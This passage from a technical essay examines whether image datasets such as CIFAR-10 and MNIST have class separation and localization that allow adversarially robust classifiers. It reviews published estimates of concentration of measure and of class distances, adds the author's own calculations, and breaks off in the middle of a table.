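Held-out images can correct for lucky choices once the search is over, but only if we can compute each image's distance from the set. For a ball, we just subtract the radius from the image's distance to the center, but for a region defined by a network, we have to find the nearest point that the network assigns to the region. Attackers face the same problem when they look for the smallest adversarial perturbation, and their methods are not guaranteed to find the nearest point.

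### The search is hard even for simple shapes

In *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions*, Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025) call finding the smallest set with a given probability "statistically intractable" in general. They therefore compare their results with the best set in a limited family, mainly balls. Even for balls, finding the smallest one that covers a given fraction of a set of points is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. It is hard to decide which points to leave out, whereas a computer can quickly find the smallest ball that encloses all of them.

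A simple approximation tries balls centred on the sample points. At least one sample point lies inside the best ball, and a ball centred there with twice the radius covers everything the best ball covers. In n dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 2ⁿ, which changes the localization rate by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Gao and colleagues' algorithm returns an ellipsoid whose volume exceeds that of the best ball by a factor of roughly exp(n^(2/3)). This gives an error of about n^(−1/3) in the rate, or 0.07 for n = 3,072, ignoring constants and smaller terms (own calculation). A robust classifier requires a rate of about 0.0003 at m = 0.0001, so the best available guarantee is far too coarse to detect it.

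Separation raises a similar problem. Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for sets that grow as little as possible when expanded. They describe this search as combinatorial even when it is restricted to simple shapes, and they used heuristics, which can miss sets that grow less.

Dropping the restriction on shape can make the search easier (own calculation). For two classes, finding the largest group of sampled images in which no two images from different classes are within 2ε of each other is a matching problem, which computers solve quickly. With three or more classes, the problem is NP-hard in general. But the resulting sets are again collections of single points, with no guarantee for new images. Simple shapes allow conclusions about new images but make the search harder.

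### Distant samples from identical classes

Suppose two classes have exactly the same distribution, spread evenly over the cube with n = 3,072. No classifier can beat guessing, with or without an attacker. The squared distance between two random points is a sum of 3,072 terms, each with mean 1/6 and variance 7/180. The sum has mean 512 and standard deviation 10.9, so a typical pair is √512 ≈ 22.6 apart (own calculation, like the rest of this subsection).

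With 10,000 images from each class, there are 100 million cross-class pairs. The squared distance between the closest pair should be about 5.6 standard deviations below the mean, or about 451, which gives a distance of about 21.2. The sample therefore looks separated for any ε up to 10.6, a change of about 49 levels per value that would be plainly visible in a photograph.

More data would not help. For m = 0.0001, ε is 0.554, so 2ε is 1.11. The chance that two random points lie within 2ε of each other is at most the volume of a ball of radius 1.11, which is about 10^−3328. Finding even one such pair would take around 10^1664 images from each class.

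The same problem can arise even when two classes have different distributions, as photographs of dogs and trucks clearly do, since ordinary classifiers tell new ones apart with high accuracy. If each class fills one half of the cube, a plane separates them perfectly when there is no attacker. But for an attacker with m = 0.0001, the inequality behind the bound of Shafahi and colleagues limits D in Pydi and Jog's formula to about 0.0055, so every classifier fails at least 49.7% of the time. Yet among 100 million pairs with one point from each class, the closest two points are still about 21 apart.

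A small change to this example produces classes that do allow a robust classifier. Each class is now spread evenly over 10^1000 points picked at random from its half of the cube, instead of over the entire half. The chance that any two points from different classes lie within 1.11 of each other is below 10^−1300. The new classes are therefore almost certainly strongly localized, with δ = η = 0, and a classifier exists that never fails at m = 0.0001.

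No test based on samples can distinguish the scattered points from the full halves. As long as no image appears twice, samples from the two have exactly the same distribution, averaged over the random choice of points. With a billion images per class, the chance of a repeat is below 10^−980. So a test that correctly does not report strong localization for the full halves will almost always fail to report it for the scattered points, which are strongly localized. This holds whatever sets the test searches and however much computing power it uses.

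### How slowly estimates improve

Published convergence rates lead to the same conclusion. Scott and Nowak prove that, for sets built by repeatedly halving the cube, the expected error in volume and probability falls at the rate (log N / N)^(1/n). Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error at n = 3,072 takes about 10^925 times as many images (own calculation). The theorem also assumes a fixed upper bound on the density and a fairly smooth boundary for the set, and for strongly localized classes the density bound would have to be enormous.

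The Wasserstein distance between a sample and a distribution measures how well the sample represents the distribution, as the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other. *A short proof on the rate of convergence of the empirical measure* (2021) shows that this distance is of order N^(−1/n) for N samples in n dimensions, if the density has positive upper and lower bounds. At n = 3,072, going from one image to 50,000 reduces N^(−1/n) by less than half a percent (own calculation).

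These rates may be too pessimistic for photographs, which are far from evenly spread. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that a distribution can have very different rates at different sample sizes. For example, points scattered around a smooth, low-dimensional surface can look low-dimensional themselves until the sample is large enough to resolve the scatter. A fast rate at the sample sizes now available therefore does not rule out finer detail in which two classes could still come close.

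Even without an attacker, estimates of the best possible accuracy converge slowly as images are added. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) estimates the lowest achievable error by comparing how many images of each class fall in small balls around the data. Smaller balls blur the densities less, but soon contain too few images to compare. With N images, the mean squared error falls as N^(−2γ/(γ+n)), where γ describes how smooth the densities are. For γ = 1 and n = 3,072, halving the mean squared error takes about 10^462 times as many images (own calculation).

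Testing whether two classes differ at all has similar limits. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010) divides the space into L cells and assumes nothing about how the cells are related. A test can then use only how often samples land in the same cell. The paper reports a result by Valiant that any test with far fewer than L^(2/3) samples will sometimes confuse two identical distributions with two that share only half their probability. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2013) gives a test that attains this rate, so the rate cannot be improved. For the 2^3072 cells of the halved cube, L^(2/3) is about 10^616 (own calculation). Real classifiers succeed with far less data because neighbouring cells contain similar pictures, but this is an assumption about the distribution that the samples alone do not establish.

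### Refuting is easier than confirming

Many close pairs of images from different classes would be strong evidence against strong localization. Suppose a sample has 10,000 images from each of two equally common classes, and 2,000 cross-class pairs lie within 2ε, with no image in more than one pair. By the midpoint argument, every classifier fails on at least 2,000 of the 20,000 images, or 10%. If an (ε, 0.05)-robust classifier existed, its expected failure rate on the sample would be at most 5%. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average is far from its expected value, its chance of failing on 10% or more of the images would be at most exp(−100) (own calculation).

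This argument applies to a single classifier that does not depend on the sample, even if we don't know which classifier it is, so it requires neither a search over sets nor uniform convergence. Because robust classifiers and strong localization are nearly equivalent, the argument also rules out strong localization with δ + η of 0.05 or less.

The absence of close pairs is weaker evidence. It shows that some classifier would be robust on the sampled images, but that classifier may have been fitted to them. On average, its failure rate on the sample also underestimates the lowest possible rate on the whole distribution, because the best classifier for a sample does at least as well there as the best classifier for the distribution. In the example of the two half-cubes, the lowest possible failure rate is 0% on the sample but at least 49.7% on the distribution. Similarly, nearest-neighbour tests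 on CIFAR-10 could have shown that the classes are too close together, but they cannot show that new images from different classes would be as far apart as the sampled ones.

Confirming strong localization requires specifying a set S_k for each class. Held-out images can then show how much of each class falls inside its own set and how much lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. In the example of the scattered points, suitable sets exist, but no feasible sample reveals them.

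### Restrictions that make the question testable

One option is to search only among sets that stay simple when expanded. Expanding a ball by 2ε just adds 2ε to its radius, so it is still easy to check whether an image lies inside. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that, for unions of balls, their estimate of concentration of measure converges to the true value if the number of images is at least the fourth power of the number of balls and both keep growing. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this condition would allow 14 balls (own calculation), although the theorem does not establish how accurate the estimate is at any particular size. If the search finds suitable sets and held-out images confirm them, the result holds for the real distribution, but a failed search does not rule out more complex sets.

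Another option is to assume that only a few dimensions of the distribution matter. If the density depends on only n′ of the n values, Scott and Nowak's method reaches a rate close to N^(−1/n′), even when those values aren't identified in advance. With n′ = 10, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many images instead of 10^925 times. What a photograph shows depends on more than a few pixels, so the comparable assumption for photographs is that they lie near a low-dimensional surface. This assumption would have to hold at distances as small as ε and exclude arrangements like the scattered points, where two classes mix at a scale that no sample resolves.

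Some convenient assumptions already determine whether the data are strongly localized. For two classes, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* that a classifier trained against attacks on a finite sample comes close to the one that makes the fewest errors without an attacker. Their argument needs enough images to reach every ball of radius ε, which they estimate at about log(1/ε)/εⁿ, and the theorem requires at most 1/ε^(3n). The theorem also assumes that both classes have a density above some positive constant everywhere in a connected region. Such classes overlap throughout the region, so they cannot be strongly localized when δ and η are close to zero.

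A trained classifier can also supply the sets, if there is a method for proving that no change of size ε or less alters its prediction on a given image. Let S_k contain the images for which the method proves that the prediction stays k. By the midpoint argument, sets for different classes are more than 2ε apart. The share of held-out images that fall in the set for their own class estimates how much probability the sets contain. Because the classifier was fixed before anyone looked at those images, this estimate doesn't require uniform convergence or assumptions about the shape of the classes.

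## Searching for sets that expand slowly in MNIST and CIFAR-10

In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues used shapes that stay simple when expanded, such as unions of balls, to estimate concentration of measure in real image datasets. If a dataset has this property, every set that holds a noticeable share of the images grows quickly when expanded, so one such set that grows slowly refutes it. They found slow-growing sets in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two papers from 2021 revised their estimates.

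### The concentration function

Let h(r, ε) be the smallest probability that a set can have after expansion by ε, if it has a probability of at least r before:

h(r, ε) = min { P(E expanded by ε) : P(E) ≥ r }.

If h(0.05, ε) is 0.99, at least 99% of the images lie within ε of any set that holds 5% of them. If it is 0.06, at least one such set grows to only 6% of the images when expanded by ε.

The error region of a classifier is the set of points it mislabels. An attacker can move an image into the error region if the image lies in the region's ε-expansion, so under attack a classifier with error rate r fails on at least a fraction h(r, ε) of the images. No larger bound holds for all classifiers, because any set E is the error region of a classifier that gives the true label outside E and a wrong label inside.

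Mahloujifar and colleagues call 1 − h(r, ε) the intrinsic robustness of the data. It is the largest share of images that any classifier with an error rate of at least r can protect from the attacker. It depends on how the images are distributed and on the size of the attack, but not on the network's design or how the images are labeled.

### Searching with boxes and balls

For attacks that limit the largest change to any single value (ℓ∞ attacks), Mahloujifar and colleagues considered error regions made up of everything outside a union of T boxes. A box sets a lower and an upper limit for each of the n values. For Euclidean attacks, they considered unions of T balls. For both shapes, the estimate from the best set of that shape converges to h as T and the number of images grow, but a practical search may miss that set.

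The search for boxes assumes that images form dense clusters and that a robust error region should stay away from them. It has four steps:

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, and keep the densest share q.
2. Divide these images into T clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Put the smallest possible box, centred on the cluster's mean, around each cluster.
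4. Expand every box by ε, and take everything outside the expanded boxes as the error region.

An attacker cannot move an image from inside an original box to outside the expanded box, so only images outside the original boxes are at risk. A binary search over q adjusts the boxes until the error region holds the required share r of the images.

For Euclidean attacks, a greedy search places the balls one at a time, each centred on a training image. The algorithm tries every image and a range of radii, and keeps the ball for which the expansion adds the fewest images.

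### Growth in MNIST and CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, the search found an error region that held 5.94% of the test images before expansion and 18.13% after. A classifier with this error region would resist attacks of this size on about 82% of images. A network that Madry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples in 2018 failed on 52.96% of images under attacks of the same size.

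That network also misclassified 12.70% of unaltered images, so Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated the search with a larger error region, which grew from 14.22% to 29.21%, still far below 52.96%. Concentration of measure therefore accounts for at most about 29 of the 53 percentage points. For MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, the error region grew from 1.35% to 8.28%, while the corresponding network failed on 10.70%. Both networks are old, and later ones are considerably more robust on CIFAR-10, so these gaps do not describe current models.

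More boxes fit the training images better but generalize less well to new ones. With 10 boxes and a maximum change of 2/255, the expanded region held 7.29% of the training images and 8.13% of the test images. With 75 boxes and a maximum change of 16/255, it held 19.77% and 28.83%. Mahloujifar and colleagues chose the number of boxes based on results on the test images, which makes the test figures slightly optimistic. Even if they had compared 100 settings, though, all the measured shares would probably be within about 2 percentage points of the true ones (own calculation).

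The Euclidean results show that CIFAR-10 is clearly not distributed uniformly on the cube (own calculation). With ε = 0.4905, a change of about 2.3 levels per pixel value, the region that the greedy search found in CIFAR-10 grew from 5.14% to 5.83%. For the uniform cube, the inequality behind the bound of Shafahi and colleagues implies that any set holding 5.14% of the volume grows to at least 34% at the same ε. With twice the ε, the CIFAR-10 region grew from 5.12% to 6.56%, while the minimum for the cube is about 80%.

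### Replacing boxes with half-spaces

Neither search was guaranteed to find the set that expands most slowly, so the true minimum growth could be much smaller. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes and balls with half-spaces. A half-space is the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary, such as all images for which a weighted sum of the pixel values is below some threshold.

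Half-spaces are the natural choice for normally distributed data. Under the standard normal distribution, no set of a given probability grows less than a half-space when distance is Euclidean. Prescott and colleagues extended the inequality to normal distributions with unequal variances and to other measures of distance, including the largest change to any value. For a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, they proved that

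P(E expanded by ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(E)) + ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the norm is the largest factor by which Σ^(1/2) can lengthen a vector, in the chosen measure of distance. The more the data vary, the larger this factor and the slower the guaranteed growth.

Expanding a half-space only shifts its threshold, so the expansion is easy to calculate. If the attacker can change every value in an image by up to ε, the threshold moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A half-space therefore expands slowly if this sum is small relative to the Euclidean length of the weights and the weighted sum of the values varies widely between images. These requirements can conflict, because putting all the weight on one value keeps the sum of absolute weights small, but a combination of many values may vary more. The search starts from the principal components, which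 are the directions in which the images vary most. It then raises the weights of each component to various powers, which shifts more weight onto the largest ones, and keeps the half-space that expands least.

Prescott and colleagues tested the method on 30,000 points from a standard normal distribution in 784 dimensions, where the correct answer is known. With changes of at most 1, the method found a region holding 50% of the probability that grew to 84.18%, against a true minimum of 84.13%. For a region holding 5%, it found growth to 26.37%, against a true minimum of 25.95%. The search with boxes found growth to 89.75% for the smaller region and nothing below 100% for the larger one.

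The shape of the boxes explains most of this failure (own calculation). Suppose the error region is everything outside a centred box and holds 5% of the normal distribution. A point lies outside the box if any of its 784 values is extreme. The expanded region contains every point with at least one value more than about 3 standard deviations from the mean, which is 89% of all points. With a half-space that depends on only one value, the attacker can reach the error region only by changing that value.

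For CIFAR-10, half-spaces reduced the estimated growth at every attack size. The table shows the share of test images in each error region before and after expansion.

| Largest change per value | Outside of boxes | Half-space |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| 4/255 | 6.05% → 13.66% | 5.22% → 5.68% |
| 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

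The true value of h can't be smaller than r, so at 8/255 it lies between 5% and about 6.3%, and concentration of measure can explain very little. For MNIST with a maximum change of 0.3, the region grew from 1.25% to only 1.75%. Mahloujifar and colleagues had concluded from their figure of 8.28% that the 2018 MNIST network was close to the best possible robustness. The new figure refutes this, because the earlier one came from the limits of the search rather than of the data.

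*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, reports that Dohmatob saw robustness on MNIST drop suddenly as the perturbation size increased, and suggested that concentration of measure might be responsible. The MNIST result also counts against this suggestion. Dohmatob's experiment tested classifiers, whereas the half-space search measures the images themselves.

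However, sets can grow slowly under ℓ∞ attacks even when points are spread perfectly evenly, so slow growth under these attacks is weak evidence of how evenly photographs are spread. In the uniform cube, the set of points whose first value is at most 0.05 holds 5% of the volume, and an attack of size 8/255 expands it to only 8.1% (own calculation). The Euclidean figures are better evidence that photographs are not spread evenly through the cube.

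### Error regions with uncertain labels

The half-space that grows least may be an implausible error region for a trained classifier. For instance, it could contain the darkest 5% of all pictures, many of which are easy to recognize. Zhang and Evans (2021) argue in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that h misses something essential because it ignores the labels.

They illustrate this with two normally distributed clusters, one per class, and a true boundary halfway between them. They prove that the set that expands most slowly is a half-space on the side of one cluster farthest from the boundary. A classifier with this error region would misclassify the clearest examples of one class and get everything else right. Real classifiers are more likely to make mistakes near the boundary, where error regions also expand faster. If each cluster's centre is 3 standard deviations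 from the boundary, an attack of 1 standard deviation expands a 5% region at the far end of one cluster to 19%, and a 5% region centred on the boundary to 26% (own calculation).

To make the error regions more realistic, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, in which several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They defined the uncertainty of an image's label as

1 − (share choosing the official label) + (share choosing the most popular other label).

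The score is 0 if everyone chooses the official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1. For the robust networks they examined, the average score of the misclassified images was between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. They therefore searched only for error regions with an average score of at least 0.17, using balls for Euclidean attacks and cubes for ℓ∞ attacks.

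Adding the label condition to the search lowered the estimated robustness. For classifiers with an error rate of at least 8% and a largest change of 8/255, the estimate fell from 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%. For an error rate of 5%, the estimate fell only from 92.4% to 91.0%, and the results with the condition varied by about 1 percentage point between runs. Under Euclidean attacks of size 1.5, the condition reduced the estimate from 91.8% to 82.9%.

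Zhang and Evans's search found one region that grows to about 18%, which shows that the maximum robustness at that error rate is at least about 82%, apart from sampling error. As in the earlier searches, another region that meets the label condition might grow less, so the maximum could be higher. The result therefore doesn't support Zhang and Evans's description of 82% as the most robustness one can hope for, or Xiong and colleagues' conclusion that there is less room for improvement than earlier work had suggested. Such estimates can change considerably with a better search, as when the half-space search raised the one for CIFAR-10 from about 82% to about 94%.

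The label condition is also fairly weak. A region meets it if another label is as popular as the official one for 17% of its images and everyone agrees on the rest (own calculation). The most uncertain images also account for little of the vulnerability of trained networks. When Zhang and Evans had one robust network abstain on the 2% of images with scores above 0.7, its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. This implies that the network had failed on roughly 85% of those images, but these failures contributed less than 2 percentage points to its 40.5% failure rate (own calculation).

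### What a slow-growing set establishes

All these searches give upper bounds on h, because restricting the shape of the sets and searching imperfectly can only make the smallest growth look larger than it is. Sampling error can make the estimate too high or too low, but it is small with thousands of held-out images. Finding a set that grows slowly is therefore good evidence that h is small.

A bound from the other side would have to hold for every possible set, which requires knowing the distribution. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) notes that it is unclear how closely the sample-based estimates match the true distribution. It assumes that a model that generates images of each class captures the distribution, and then studies the limits on robustness for the generated images. Prescott and colleagues object that generated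 images may be distributed differently from real ones.

As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out, these studies also used only low-resolution datasets and did not examine what happens to the same pictures as the resolution rises. The half-space figures for CIFAR-10 are for 32 × 32 pixel images, and it is unknown whether h stays close to r at 224 × 224.

More importantly, h concerns only classifiers that already make errors. A perfect classifier has an empty error region, which stays empty under expansion, so its intrinsic robustness is 100% for any data. This includes the two classes that each fill half of the cube, because when an attacker pushes an image into the other half, the other class's label counts as correct.

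A robust classifier in the stricter sense must give the changed image the same class as the original. The two definitions agree only if no change of size ε alters the true class. Prescott and colleagues write that their estimates "prove the existence of a rather robust classifier". Their classifier gives the true label everywhere outside the half-space, and they acknowledge that it may not be learnable. It is robust in the stricter sense only if the true label also stays the same within ε of nearly every image, which is essentially the separation between classes that strong localization requires. They assume this separation and do not test it.

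The half-space results show that a 5% error rate on CIFAR-10 does not make widespread adversarial examples unavoidable, at least for ℓ∞ attacks of up to 16/255. A theorem that applies to every imperfect classifier therefore cannot explain why trained networks are vulnerable to these attacks.

### A ball and distant clusters

A dataset can have concentration of measure, be localized, both, or neither. A few artificial distributions with n = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, show this (own calculation, like the rest of this subsection).

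A first example is a set of images spread evenly over a ball of radius 0.5 at the centre of the cube. The ball fills about 10^−4390 of the cube, so the images are localized at a rate of 3.3 with C = 1, far above the 0.0003 that a robust classifier requires at m = 0.0001. But the ball also has concentration of measure. Daniely's 2025 paper lists the ball, the sphere and the cube as spaces where earlier work used this property to prove that adversarial examples are abundant.

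The ball has the same property as the sphere. If a point is uniformly distributed on a sphere in n + 2 dimensions, dropping its last two coordinates gives a point uniformly distributed in the n-dimensional ball of the same radius. Dropping coordinates never increases a distance, so sets in the ball grow at least as fast as the corresponding sets on the sphere. With a radius of 0.5, a typical point is about 0.009 from any plane through the centre. Any set containing 5% of the ball's volume therefore grows to more than 99.9% when expanded by 0.05, which is less than a quarter of a level per value.

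Replacing the ball with 20 balls of radius 0.01, more than 2 units apart and each holding 5% of the images, makes the distribution even more localized, because together they fill less than 10^−9000 of the cube. But a set consisting of one whole ball still holds only 5% of the images after it is expanded by 0.55, because the other balls are more than 2 units away. The distribution therefore does not have concentration of measure.

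A distribution can also have neither property. If the images are spread evenly over the points whose first value is below 0.25 or above 0.75, they fill half the cube of possible images. Each of the two slabs holds 50% of the images and gains none when expanded by less than 0.5. So sets can grow slowly, as in CIFAR-10, even when the distribution fills half the cube.

The clusters also show that h is a poor measure of class separation. It is the same whether every cluster is an even mixture of dogs and trucks or ten clusters contain only dogs and ten only trucks. In the first case, no classifier can tell the two classes apart, even without an attacker, while in the second a classifier can be perfectly robust. Even with perfectly separated classes, a classifier that gets 5% of each cluster wrong, instead of one whole cluster, has a misclassified point within 0.001 of nearly every image.

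Fast growth would not have ruled out a robust classifier either. Suppose that dogs fill one ball of radius 0.5 and trucks another, with a gap of 2 units between them. The data are strongly localized, and a classifier with its boundary halfway between the balls makes no errors, even after changes of up to 1 unit. But any classifier that errs on 5% of the images must err on at least 5% of one ball, and nearly every image in that ball lies within 0.05 of an error. A change of less than a quarter of a level per value can then cause errors on at least 49.9% of all images, even though the two classes are 40 times that far apart.

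## Distances between image classes

Strong localization requires the classes to be separated. The growth of sets in CIFAR-10 and MNIST does not show how far apart the classes are, so this has to be measured on its own. The natural approach is to compute distances between images with different labels, but Xiong and colleagues note that there is no standard way to measure separation in a concrete dataset. Some studies look for the closest pair of images from different classes, while others calculate how many images any classifier must misclassify because of such pairs.

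### The closest pair

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a distribution r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measured distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value (ℓ∞). For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house-number digits) and Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine classes.

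| Dataset | Usual attack size ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed 2ε, so no attack of the usual size can turn two differently labelled images into the same image. For the CIFAR-10 training images, this holds up to ε = 0.106, or about 27 levels per value.

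Yang and colleagues also proved that, for any r-separated distribution, there is a classifier that labels every image correctly, even after changes of up to r. The classifier gives each point the label of the nearest class. A change smaller than r leaves an image closer to its own class than to any other, so it keeps its label. The classifier is also locally smooth, because its scores are the distances to the classes divided by r, which change by at most 1/r per unit of distance. As in Theorem 3.1, the construction requires knowing where each class lies, not just having a sample from it.

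Robust training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and earlier researchers had suggested that this trade-off might be inevitable. One of their arguments used an artificial distribution in which accuracy and robustness conflict, but the classes in that distribution overlap. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They acknowledged that their theorem is about distributions, while they measured only samples. They thought close pairs of images from different classes might exist in the full distribution but must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

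The result implies little about Euclidean attacks. If two images are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, at least one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, but the rest may be identical, so their Euclidean distance could also be just 0.212. The table therefore guarantees Euclidean separation in CIFAR-10 only up to ε = 0.106, which is about half a level per value if spread evenly (own calculation).

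### Duplicates and wrong labels

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet hold only after some cleaning. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, so the smallest distance between classes is 0 before cleaning. Another very close pair is also labelled 1 and 5, and one of these labels is clearly wrong. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images. In Restricted ImageNet, they found three pictures that appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other very noisy images.

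A single bad pair can reduce a dataset's smallest distance to zero, even though it forces a classifier to fail on only one of 73,257 images. Strong localization allows such exceptions through δ and η, so removing a handful of images is harmless here.

Mislabelled images often don't affect the smallest distance, because they lower it only if the sample also contains a very similar image with a different label. As a control, Yang and colleagues gave every image a random label and measured the distances again. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 from test to training images, both above the required 0.062. MNIST also passed, with 0.231 and 0.290 against a required 0.2. But no classifier can predict random labels for new images better than chance. Real images therefore behave like the earlier example, in which samples from two identical classes look well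 separated.

Random labels reduced the smallest distance between images with different labels to 0.012 in SVHN and to 0 in Restricted ImageNet, where some pictures appear more than once. Yang and colleagues concluded that images from different classes are much further apart than images from the same class. This is true of the closest pairs, but not of typical CIFAR-10 images. The average distance from a test image to the nearest training image with a different label was 0.479 with the original labels and 0.475 with random ones. If most images had a much closer neighbour in their own class, that neighbour would usually have received a different random label, and the average would have fallen much further.

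### Keeping only the isolated images

Pal and colleagues allowed for exceptions by discarding images with close neighbours. They treated the CIFAR-10 test set as the whole distribution, ranked its 10,000 images by distance to their nearest neighbour, and kept the m most isolated. The kept images of class k form the set S_k.

Let d be the smallest distance between a kept image and any other image in the test set, kept or discarded. For any ε below d/2, the condition on η then holds with η = 0. The missing mass δ is the largest share of images discarded from any class. Pal and colleagues repeated this for several values of m and plotted the separation against the share of images kept. As m falls, both ε and δ rise. By Theorem 3.1, for each point on the curve there is a classifier that fails on at most a share δ of the test images under changes of up to ε.

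The curve is pessimistic for the test set itself. The ranking penalizes an image for having a close neighbour of the same class, although this causes no confusion. When two images of different classes are each other's nearest neighbours, the ranking also treats them equally and tends to discard both, even though discarding one would be enough. With two classes, a matching algorithm finds the smallest number of images that a classifier has to discard.

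### Matching close pairs

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proves essentially the same two-class formula as Pydi and Jog and applies it to image datasets. By the midpoint argument, whenever two images from different classes are within 2ε of each other, any classifier fails on at least one of them. Several of these close pairs can share an image, so one failure can account for all of them. The minimum number of failures is the size of the largest matching, which is the largest set of close pairs with no image in common.

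An example with two dogs and two trucks shows how this works (own calculation). The distances between them are:

| | Truck C | Truck D |
|---|---|---|
| Dog A | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Dog B | 2.7 | 2.3 |

With ε = 1, pairs closer than 2 conflict, so dog A conflicts with both trucks. Both pairs contain dog A, so the largest matching has one pair and every classifier fails on at least one of the four images, or 25%. A classifier can fail only on dog A by labelling everything within 1 of a truck "truck" and everything within 1 of dog B "dog". With ε = 1.2, dog B also conflicts with truck D. Matching A with C and B with D gives two separate pairs, so the minimum rises to 50%, the same error as always answering "truck".

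For two classes, the smallest set of images that breaks every conflict is always the same size as the largest matching. This is the König–Egerváry theorem, and it makes the bound exact for the sample. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also covers other kinds of attack, and distinguishes this minimum from the failure rate, under attack, of the classifier that is best without an attacker.

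Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, such as cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They computed the distances between all 4 million cross-class pairs, marked the pairs more than 2ε apart, and used a standard algorithm to find the matching with the fewest marked pairs. For ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the bound was almost always zero until ε reached 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. For CIFAR-10, the bound stayed at zero until ε passed 0.2, a change of 51 levels per value.

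That threshold depends strongly on the sample. Yang and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.212 in the full CIFAR-10 training set, which has ten classes and 50,000 images. With that distance, the bound becomes nonzero at ε = 0.106, about half the value for the two-class sample (own calculation).

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, matching pairs is not enough. Suppose images of a dog, a truck and a ship are all within 2ε of one another. A classifier that gives each point a single label can protect only one of them, so it fails on the other two. If no point is within ε of all three, a classifier that answers at random can do better. At points within ε of two of the images, it gives each of their labels half the time, so it fails on each image half the time. If some point is within ε of all three, the minimum failure rate is two thirds for both kinds of classifier.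 For three equidistant images, such a point exists only if the distance between them is at most 1.73ε (own calculation).

In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) used a linear program to find the lowest failure rate any classifier could achieve on a sample of images under attack. Each image gets a probability of being classified correctly. If an attacker can move a group of images from different classes to a common point, their probabilities add up to at most 1. The program maximizes the average probability, and the lowest failure rate is 1 minus that maximum.

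The number of groups grows so quickly that Dai and colleagues could not solve the full problem for ten classes. Using only pairs gives a lower bound on the failure rate, and adding groups of three or four can only raise that bound. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, the calculation took about three minutes with pairs and three hours with groups of three, and did not finish within a day with groups of four. They obtained an upper bound from an extension of the Caro–Wei theorem, which guarantees that a graph contains a large set of points with no connections between them. The two bounds were nearly equal at the attack sizes used in practice.

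For CIFAR-10 with Euclidean attacks, Dai and colleagues report a lowest possible failure rate of zero at ε = 1 and ε = 2 (about 9 levels per value at ε = 2). At ε = 3, or 14 levels, the training set contains about 3 million conflicting groups of three images, so the rate must be above zero. It is probably still low, because including these groups and another 10 million groups of four did not change the bound from pairs. The upper bound rises steeply only from about ε = 4.5.

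For MNIST, the rate at ε = 2 must be at least about 0.14% for all ten digits (own calculation), not zero as they report. They calculate a rate of 0.45% at that size for the digits 1, 4 and 7, which make up about 30% of the dataset.

These thresholds are well below half the typical distance between classes. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class ranges from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks, so a typical image has no conflict until ε is between about 4 and 5.5. In MNIST, the averages range from 4.3 for ones to 7.1 for zeros. The CIFAR-10 class pair with the most conflict is bird-deer, followed by bird-frog and frog-deer. Cat-dog is not among these pairs, although cats and dogs look more alike to a person. Pixel distances may therefore reflect backgrounds and overall colour more than the animals.

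### From the sample to the distribution

All these results are too optimistic about the underlying distribution. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it. The lowest failure rate also tends to be lower for a sample than for the distribution, and Pal and colleagues' curve has the same bias.

Dai and colleagues' results for the digits 1, 4 and 7 show the size of this effect. The table gives the lowest failure rate for three samples.

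| ε | 1,000 training images per digit | All training images (about 6,000 per digit) | 1,000 test images per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
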